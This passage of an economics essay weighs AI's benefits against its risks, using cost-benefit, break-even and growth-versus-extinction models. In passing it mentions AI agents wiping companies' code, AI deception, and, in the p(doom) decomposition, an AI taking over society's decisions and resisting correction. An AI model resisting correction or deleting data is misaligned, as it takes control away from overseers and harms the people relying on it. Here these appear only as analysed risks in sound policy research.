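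However, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only its users, their scores would have had to fall by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe. Offering the chatbot may have changed how instructors taught or how students used other AI tools, or the 15 instructors who received it may have had weaker classes by chance.

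*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the claim that AI generally harms learning. The trial covered 7,200 students and measured learning with exams that did not allow AI. Most instructors built tools that made students attempt a problem before seeing an answer. The instructors also had technical help from the researchers, and many universities may not offer such help.

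These trials differ in country, subject and age group, so the table alone can't prove that the way students use AI explains the results. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a cleaner test, which Oreopoulos and Low describe. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it, while a version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. The students with unrestricted access might well have wanted a substantial payment to give it up, so a consumer surplus survey could have counted their access as a benefit even though it hurt their exam results.

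### Gains and losses at work

As in the example of the translators, a total can hide some people's losses behind other people's gains. How much that matters depends partly on how well off each person already was. Suppose AI raises a shareholder's income from $200,000 to $210,000 and cuts a clerk's from $20,000 to $16,000. Their combined income rises by $6,000, but the shareholder gains 5% while the clerk loses 20%, and most people would expect the clerk's loss to matter more. Many economists treat a larger total as an improvement because the shareholder could pay the clerk $4,000 and still be $6,000 better off, but the clerk remains worse off unless someone makes that payment.

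So far, consumers seem to have benefited from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate of $172 billion in US consumer surplus with about $14 billion in worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. The comparison is some evidence against the claim that owners of capital get nearly all the gains, but it leaves out sales to businesses and doesn't show what happens to people whose wages AI reduces. The United Nations panel warns that, without investment in skills and labour-market institutions, AI could displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital.

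The clearest warning sign concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

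Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so AI is not the only possible cause. The study compares workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks that hit all of a firm's staff equally, but not of a shock that makes firms stop hiring junior programmers in particular. The Danish finding of almost no average change in pay or hours doesn't contradict the study's result, because an average over all ages can hide a fall among the youngest workers.

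The customer-support trial found that novices gained the most from AI, but those gains could also reduce demand for their work. If each novice resolves 34% more problems per hour, a firm with a fixed number of problems needs about 25% fewer novice hours. Employment falls unless lower costs bring in enough new work. Firms may also train fewer beginners than the economy needs, because a firm that pays to train one may lose that worker to a competitor.

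New kinds of work could eventually make up for the losses. The United Nations panel notes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were kinds of work that had emerged since 1945. That change took seven decades, however, and people who couldn't start a career in 2025 would get little help from jobs created in 2040.

### Gains and risks between countries

Use of AI is also uneven between countries. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 14% in the global South. Poorer countries have pressed to close this gap. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China and co-sponsored by over 140 countries, on building AI capacity in developing countries.

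The case for faster access to AI depends on what people have without it. In Sierra Leone, qualified teachers are scarce, and fewer than two thirds of students complete junior secondary school. A chatbot may add a lot for a child without an excellent teacher, though it adds little for a child who has one, and the same is true of patients and doctors. If a government in Washington or Brussels delays a model after counting only its own citizens' losses, it may leave out the people who would lose the most, whose losses are an externality of the delay.

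The argument is strong for access in general but weaker as an objection to safeguards on new frontier models. The Sierra Leone trial used versions of Gemini that were already public, and it also needed tablets or computers and trained teachers. A three-month delay to the next model would not harm a school that is still waiting for tablets. Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, could harm poorer countries more, because local developers can adapt such models to their own languages without depending on a foreign company's service.

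Poorer countries also share the risks of a fast release. An engineered pandemic would reach even people who had never used AI. The United Nations panel finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models for themselves.

Whether the benefits of an early release outweigh its risks can depend on how an analyst values the lives of the people exposed. Suppose the release brings $1,000 to each person in a rich country and $20 to each person in a poor one, and exposes everyone to an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death. If the analyst values each expected death at $10 million, the risk costs each person $100. Residents of the rich country then gain a net $900 each, and residents of the poor country lose a net $80 each.

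But a poor country's government would normally use a much lower value, because people with less money can spend less on safety. At $200,000 per expected death, the risk costs each resident $2, and the release leaves them $18 better off. The lower value is justifiable in that someone on a very low income might reasonably prefer $20 worth of food or medicine to a tiny reduction in risk. But using lower values for poorer people in a worldwide assessment makes a danger look smaller simply because the people it threatens are poor.

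## What safeguards cost and when they pay for themselves

A safeguard benefits society if it prevents more expected harm than it costs, but the company deciding whether to adopt it may gain much less. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion can spend $300 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, for a net gain to society of $700 million. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, even if a court holds it fully liable, so the safeguard saves the company at most 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. A developer that cared only about its own finances would turn the safeguard down.

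The externality argument for requiring mitigations is that developers may not pay for most of the harm their AI causes, just as polluters don't pay for most of the damage they do to the climate. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* applies this argument to the risk that AI helps someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The usual remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. That works for moderate harms, but the largest ones would bankrupt the developer long before it had paid in full.

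Safety knowledge creates a second gap between private and social benefit, because rivals can use it too. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs $150 million to develop and is worth $50 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $250 million, but no single developer has reason to pay for it alone. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, argues more generally that some kinds of research stay underfunded when commercial incentives alone guide spending, even though US firms invested about $109 billion in AI in 2024. The argument is weaker for safety work that also improves the product, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, which makes it both safer and easier to sell.

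Competition also makes caution more expensive for a developer than for society. If a three-month delay costs a company $1 billion in sales, and $800 million of that goes to rivals with similar models, the company loses the full $1 billion even though most of the customers still get what they wanted. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A rule that binds every competitor removes much of this problem, since nobody gains customers by skipping safety tests, but a national rule doesn't bind foreign rivals.

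### Whether accidents slow adoption

Developers have some selfish reasons to be careful. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel make the broader claim that harm from AI erodes trust and so slows adoption.

There is little evidence that safeguards pay for themselves by increasing the use of AI. FAS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* cites polling in which only 32% of Americans said they trust AI, and predicts that low trust will slow adoption. But over a billion people use conversational AI every week, so many people evidently use tools they don't trust. Trust may matter more when a hospital or bank considers letting AI act without supervision. A poll of the general public can't show how much more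 those institutions would use AI if it were safer.

Matheny of RAND warned a US congressional committee that a major AI accident could end the US lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents set back acceptance of reactors. The comparison has some merit, but US utilities were cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Utilities could also get the same electricity from coal, whereas a firm that gave up AI might have no equally good substitute.

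Self-driving cars are a closer parallel. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo, its main rival, kept expanding. The accident ruined Cruise without stopping the technology, which suggests that careless firms can lose their reputation without harming careful ones when customers and regulators can tell them apart. If they can't, one developer's accident damages trust in all the others, and that loss of trust is an externality too.

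Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that accidents directly reduce the value of AI, whatever their effect on trust, and that they may be unavoidable when firms connect unpredictable agents to already complicated systems. Agents have already wiped companies' code, and in a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five firms using AI said it had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. Jackson concludes that a country or firm that adopts advanced AI later but manages its risks better could overtake an early leader.

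How soon a safer follower catches up with the leader depends heavily on how much accidents cost. Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from advanced AI, and the first starts two years earlier. If accidents cost the leader $20 billion a year and the follower $10 billion, the follower's total net gains match the leader's 18 years after the leader started. If accidents cost the leader $40 billion a year instead, that happens after six years. Jackson's own scenarios use a range of assumed accident costs rather than measured ones, so they show only that safety could be a competitive advantage.

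### What developers and users give up

Safeguards have several kinds of cost, and the most visible, such as testing, are often the smallest. The US government's main testing body for advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an operating budget of $15 million. The think tank IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to do the AI-readiness work that the government's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Even the larger figure is about 0.02% of the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms spent on capital projects in 2025.

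Delay usually costs more than the tests themselves. But holding back a new model costs users only the improvement it would have brought, because they keep the old one. Stanford's July 2026 survey put the yearly value of all generative AI to US users at $183 billion. If a new generation of models raised that by 10%, a three-month delay would cost these users about $4.6 billion. Counting the full value of AI over those three months would overstate the cost tenfold, at $46 billion. The cost may still exceed $4.6 billion, since the survey leaves out most of the gains to businesses.

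Other safeguards remove functions. A filter that blocks questions about viruses will stop some would-be attackers and some vaccine researchers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) criticizes restrictions on AI models in general for impeding beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Giving approved researchers access to an unfiltered version, as Anthropic does with Mythos, preserves some of those beneficial uses but adds the expense of verifying the researchers' identities.

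Safety research needs computing power that a company could otherwise use to serve customers or develop better models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. Taking the computing power from customer service doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models, so customers can lose more in the end. Which choice leaves customers worse off depends on how much they would gain once the period of rapid development is over.

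In Gan's main calibration, taking computing power for safety research from customers, with the largest share early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule tested that also slows capability research does at most one percentage point better. These are large benefits for a limited loss of service, but they depend on the model's assumption about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. The starting risks of 75% and 25% are also assumptions.

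### Estimates for actual laws

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance costs at €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring. Checks to verify compliance could cost another €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the system's value.

A study that the Commission ordered from the think tank CEPS and its partners gave a much higher figure of €29,277, or 17%, for meeting all the main requirements. The Commission's figure was lower mainly because the Commission assumed that firms already did much of the work, such as testing accuracy, for their own reasons. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, drew on the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

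Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of CEPS replied that Mueller had misused the 17% figure. It applied only to firms that didn't already meet any of the requirements, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of all AI. If the share is 10%, even the full 17% adds only 1.7% to total AI spending. The CEPS researchers have the stronger argument, but it also affects the estimate of benefits. If firms already do most of what a law requires, the law costs less but also prevents less harm than it appears to. Anyone who assumes good existing practice when estimating costs must also assume it when estimating benefits.

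Average compliance costs also hide the heavier burden on small firms. The CEPS study put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost alone is 2–3% of annual revenue for a firm with a turnover of €10 million, and almost nothing for one with €10 billion. These fixed costs give large firms an advantage, and if smaller competitors leave the market, customers may pay higher prices, which compliance estimates don't include.

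*Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. Many of the researchers who give high estimates of AI risk don't work for these companies. A rule's design also matters more than its supporters' motives. For example, a testing requirement that applies only to models costing over $100 million to train puts no burden on a small firm that builds products with someone else's model.

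The figures for the AI Act are of little use for estimating the cost of such frontier rules, since the Commission's 2021 proposal had no requirements for general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that delays and simplifies parts of the Act. It expected the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure includes changes to privacy and cybersecurity rules, so the savings from the AI changes are smaller. It also doesn't subtract any harm that the delayed rules would have prevented.

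The consultancy Frontier Economics tried to compare different kinds of AI rules in *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the UK government. It compared two hypothetical regimes, a central AI regulator and new AI duties for existing regulators, with a baseline of no new AI rules. The model covered banned products, compliance costs, consumer trust and the effect of uncertainty on investment. In the model, bans reduced the value of the AI market far more than any other measure.

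Bans had the largest cost in the Frontier Economics study, partly because they remove all of a product's revenue. If a product earns £10 million a year, compliance costs of 5% take away £500,000, while a ban takes away all £10 million. Market value overstates the loss to society, though, because customers will spend some of the money on other things and the product's developers can work elsewhere. Frontier Economics also called bans the main regulatory tool for preventing harm, but found it impossible to quantify the benefits of doing so. It therefore insisted that readers consider the numbers together with the discussion of harms.

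Frontier Economics warned that its estimates might be too low because they left out effects on research and on the productivity of firms that buy AI. But it also found that greater consumer trust could offset much of the cost of regulation. This is the most direct attempt to include trust in a cost estimate, though the consultants called the finding only indicative because they had so little information on trust.

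### How US agencies weigh a rule

US federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations. An agency drafts a rule and an analysis of it, then sends both to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks the analysis and often asks for changes. The agency then publishes the proposal, collects public comments and revises the text. OIRA reviews the final version, and opponents can then challenge the rule in court.

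In a cost-benefit analysis of a safeguard, the AI benefits that people lose because of the safeguard count as a cost. If a testing rule delays new models and users lose $2 billion worth of better service, that loss is a cost, as are the testers' salaries. The cyberattacks that the rule prevents count as a benefit. The rest of AI's benefits are left out, because people would enjoy them with or without the rule.

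Cost-benefit analysis may work against frontier AI rules. A company can tell the agency what compliance will cost, but nobody can document the losses from a disaster that didn't happen. If the agency leaves the disaster out because it has no reliable estimate, the rule will appear to have costs and no benefits.

Discounting, which reduces the value of future costs and benefits, can have a similar effect. White House guidance from 2003, which President Trump ordered reinstated in January 2025, tells agencies to use yearly rates of 3% and 7%. A $100 billion loss 20 years from now counts as $55 billion today at 3%, but only $26 billion at 7%. A safeguard's costs mostly come early, so discounting reduces them less.

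Trump also ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to keep the total cost of new rules that fiscal year, minus the savings from repeals, below zero. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, this limit ignores benefits, so it can block a rule whose benefits are many times its costs. The order exempts national security rules, which might include some rules for frontier models.

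On the other side, ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives great weight to large risks to life. Suppose a rule lowers by 1 in 10,000 the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million Americans. That prevents 100 expected deaths a year, and preventing them is worth $1 billion at $10 million per life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the interests of people alive now are therefore enough to justify preventing catastrophes, without relying on longtermism, a view that gives great moral weight to people who will live in the distant future. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* uses the same $10 million figure to justify spending whole percentage points of GDP.

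In practice, the analysis also blocks few rules. Agencies withdraw only about 6% of rules during OIRA's review, and not always because of their costs. Many analyses are superficial, and officials often write them after settling on the rule. Courts strike down roughly 30% of challenged rules, mostly on legal or procedural grounds. Judges have usually accepted an agency's assumptions when it gave a reasoned explanation for them. They may become stricter in general because the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, under which courts accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

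Cost-benefit analysis doesn't seem to be inherently biased, but agencies can easily apply it in a biased way. Some costs of regulation are as hard to count as avoided disasters. A rule might delay a discovery that nobody knows is missing, and an agency that adds up only compliance costs will treat that loss as zero too. The main danger for frontier AI rules is that an analyst will enter zero for an unknown number that could decide the result.

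### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis avoids that mistake. Instead of estimating the probability of a disaster and calculating whether a safeguard is worthwhile, the analyst starts with the safeguard's cost and calculates how probable the disaster would have to be. The 2003 White House guidance recommends a version of it for benefits that an agency can't quantify, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism. A safeguard pays for itself if:

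yearly cost ≤ yearly probability of the harm × share of the harm averted × loss if it happens

Dividing both sides by the last two terms gives the lowest probability at which the safeguard is worth buying. The table shows this probability for a safeguard that costs $500 million a year and prevents a quarter of the expected harm.

| Loss if the harm happens | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Two incidents a year |
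| $10 billion | 20% a year |
| $100 billion | 2% a year |
| $10 trillion (a million deaths) | 0.02% a year |

The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack is above 2% a year. Someone who thinks the chance is between 3% and 10% therefore doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the range is 0.5% to 10%, the decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 2%.

In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025), RAND researchers Brian Jackson and David Frelinger apply this logic to AI. They ask under what conditions the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI incidents would justify the costs. They base their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with damage ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. The same safeguard can therefore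 be worth its cost against the larger incidents but not the smaller ones.

A second RAND study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026), uses break-even analysis to test whether a $10 billion research investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. That is about three times the $3.3 billion the US government spent on all non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

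A simple calculation shows what the government's $10 billion investment in research must achieve to break even. Suppose the results stay useful for ten years, and each year would otherwise bring a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss. The expected loss over the decade is $20 billion, so the research must avert half of it, which would be difficult for any research programme. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, averting 5% is enough. The research could also pay for itself without preventing a disaster. If more trustworthy AI raised US output by just 0.01%, or about $3 billion a year, the gains would exceed $10 billion in under four years. This benefit depends on a link between trust and adoption, for which the evidence is weak.

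Smaller investments break even with a much smaller reduction in risk. Raising the US testing centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million costs $69 million a year. That breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.07 percentage points. If that probability is 2%, the extra testing has to avert only about 3.5% of the risk.

Insurers could supply better figures for the loss. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose extending the US terrorism insurance exercise to AI. The 2026 exercise combined a cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of over $240 billion. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million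 a year. Insurers would estimate only the losses, which suits break-even analysis because it calculates the probability at which a safeguard breaks even.

The share of harm averted is harder to estimate. Because the effectiveness of the available measures remains uncertain, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar consulted 24 US experts on which ones would best reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe (*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026). For now, the best figures are also expert opinion. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would lower the five-year chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. If a catastrophe costs at least $100 billion, that reduction is worth at least $9.5 billion over five years, so by these estimates the mitigations could cost up to $1.9 billion a year and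 still break even.

If the assumed loss is large enough, almost any safeguard can look worthwhile, even a useless one. With a loss of $10 trillion, a $500 million safeguard breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by 1 in 20,000, an effect too small for any test to detect. The calculation is therefore most useful for safeguards with a known mechanism, and for comparing safeguards against the same danger, where the size of the loss cancels out.

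Safeguards also overlap. Suppose the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and each of two safeguards would halve it at a cost of $700 million. Either one alone averts $1 billion and is worth buying. Once the first is in place, only $1 billion of expected loss remains, so the second averts $500 million, which is less than it costs. An agency that assessed each one separately, against a baseline with no safeguards, would buy both.

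### How long a safeguard keeps its value

The calculations so far assume that a safeguard keeps working. That is doubtful for restrictions on dangerous capabilities, because a capability becomes cheaper to copy once one developer has shown that it is possible. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models actors who each compare what a capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. As hardware and algorithms improve, the cost falls and more actors find the capability worth having. The authorities then have more people to watch, so controls can weaken even if the policy never changes.

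An invented example illustrates the timescale. Suppose a model that can attack power grids costs $100 million to reproduce today, the cost falls by two thirds each year, and a criminal group would pay $1 million for it. The group could afford the model in a little over four years. A chip export control that doubled the group's costs would delay it by less than eight months. Raising the costs tenfold would delay it by about two years.

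Whether a control pays for itself depends on how long it holds. A control that costs $2 billion to set up and averts $1 billion of expected loss a year is well worth buying if it lasts ten years, but a poor investment if it lasts eight months. Multiplying the first year's savings by ten would make it look worthwhile in both cases.

A short delay can still be valuable if people use it to build defences that outlast it. The restriction on Mythos gave software makers time to repair flaws, and those repairs will still work after criminals get a similar model, provided they are installed on the computers people use.

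Sytsma recommends using the time to put safeguards at later steps between the model and the harm. An AI model can be copied at almost no cost, but a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which may stay scarce even after the model is widely available. Bernardi and colleagues likewise argue for adapting society to advanced AI as well as restricting it, because restrictions become less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such defences also do not restrict the model's legitimate users. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse an order for a dangerous virus without preventing anyone from asking a chatbot about biology, but this works only if every company that sells synthetic DNA checks its orders.

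## Economic models of growth against extinction risk

Break-even analysis takes most of AI's benefits as given. Some economists have tried to use a single equation to weigh much faster growth against a chance that AI kills everyone. They measure both in welfare, meaning how good people's lives are, added up over all people and over time.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built the best-known of these models. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in an economics journal in 2024), he supposes that AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% a year to 10% but could cause human extinction. He chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

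In the simpler of his two versions, each year of using the AI carries a 1% chance of extinction. To compare that with extra growth, Jones needs the value of a year of life. The usual US figure of $10 million per life, spread over about 40 remaining years, comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. For one more year of AI, this gives:

expected cost = 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption

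benefit = 10% of consumption

"The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk", by Charles Jones, compares the growth AI could bring with the chance that it causes human extinction. In one example, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss equals 6% of consumption, and the first year is worth the risk. If the chance of extinction were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, more than the gain, and people should never start using the AI. Jones made up both extinction risks for illustration, and he thinks the true figure could be either.

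Even at 1%, people should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. An extra $1,000 means a lot to someone who can barely afford food and little to a millionaire, but both lose everything if they die. In this example, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, despite a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a total extinction risk of 4%.

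Jones's second version has a single moment of danger. Either everyone dies when the AI is introduced, or growth stays at 10% for good. With γ at 2, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's and death counts as zero. Life today is therefore worth 6, and even unlimited consumption can't raise it above 7. Jones discounts future welfare at 2% a year, half for impatience (after allowing for births) and half for ordinary mortality. Adding up all future years gives:

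without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI, if everyone survives: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

The first term is what the future would be worth with unlimited consumption. The second is the welfare people miss because their consumption is limited, and it is smaller when consumption grows faster. Success raises welfare by only about 5%, so the largest acceptable chance of extinction is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%.

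The table gives this cut-off for other cases. The last two columns assume that AI immediately makes consumption unlimited, which Jones calls a singularity.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, a singularity justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because people are already close to the most welfare that consumption can give them. Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from discounting. If AI halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, and the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The first term rises from 350 to about 467, and the total to 458. The cut-off becomes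 1 − 325 ÷ 458, or 29%.

Most estimates of γ are above 1, and Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing because they would justify any risk short of certain extinction to reach a singularity. With γ at 2, the cut-off is 4.9% for an AI that only makes people richer and 29% for one that also doubles their lifespan. The median estimates in the survey of AI researchers described earlier, 5% and 10%, are above the first cut-off and far below the second. Someone who accepts those estimates should therefore reject the first AI and accept the second.

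This argument for haste is weaker than it seems because the model compares developing AI now with never developing it. If a safer system could deliver the same cures ten years later, the benefit of taking the risk now would be only ten extra years of cures. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk can be lowered. TomHoulden (2024) extended the model to allow a pause and, after correcting an error in his code, found cases where some pause is best.

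The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much extinction risk to accept. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times a year's consumption and should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should refuse anything above 0.8%. Extinction would kill them both, so they can't each choose their own level of risk.

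### Why a similar model gives a much lower cut-off

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious answer with a similar model. They divide the path to extinction into steps. AI that can do all human work arrives (probability p₁) and takes over the main decisions in society (p₂). Its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). If they don't, they may still go wrong later, and the AI may resist correction (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent loss of human power is:

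p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each step has a 50% chance, the result is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner provide such combinations only as illustrations. They mainly ask what risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity should accept if AI would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept a risk of 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2.

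Jones's cut-off for γ of 2 was 4.9%, thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's. Most of the gap comes from the value of being alive in each model. Jones takes it from government figures, which make a year of life worth six times a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero for someone at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Replacing 430 with six, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

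Growiec and Prettner's cut-offs are therefore much too strict if the value people put on their own safety is a good guide. Their model and Jones's both still imply that when γ is above 1, further increases in growth do little to raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 1.5, raising AI-driven growth from 10% to 40% lifts Growiec and Prettner's cut-off only from 0.18% to 0.30%.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

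Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. If s is the share of GDP spent on lowering the risk, the best choice satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Jones suggests cautious values for the other two. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, and the risk is 1%, the rule gives:

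0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So s is also about 1.8%. One per cent of US GDP is over $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), so 1.8% is about $560 billion a year. By contrast, the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024, according to an estimate in Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*.

Jones's full model gives higher numbers. In the baseline, people care only about their own lives and face a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

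| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average best share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. As an approximation, this happens when the following product is below 1:

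effectiveness of a year's GDP × years of spending × value of the removable risk

In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The 0.6 means removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP to people alive today. If spending were one-fifth as effective, or the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would fall below 1.

Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP, but removing two thirds of the removable risk is worth only about 40% of a year's GDP by Jones's own valuation. The formula in his March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

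If the cost covers all ten years, the product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best baseline spending is zero. The corrected equation gives just under 3% of GDP a year if one future generation counts, and about 8% if the ten-year risk is 5% instead of 1%. Spending whole percentage points of GDP therefore seems justified only if the risk is well above 1% or future people count to some extent, whereas Jones had concluded that neither condition was necessary.

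With the same correction, the simple rule's 1.8% becomes a total for the decade, or about $56 billion a year in the United States. That is still several hundred times what the world spent in 2024. The simple rule and the full model now give different results because they make different assumptions about how much the first dollars achieve. Under the simple rule, the first few billion achieve a great deal and later billions much less. In the full model, the first billion achieves only slightly more than the tenth. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, though the simple rule's assumption is more plausible for a neglected field where some cheap tests and security measures have yet to be carried out.

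A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post raised a different objection, asking why anyone should spend up to $10 million to save a life from AI when some charities save one in a poor country for about $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was following the rules of US government analysis, which counts American lives. This seems right. The charity figure is a good reason for a donor to give to global health, but a government that already spends millions per life saved on road safety and clean air can't use it to dismiss only AI safety.

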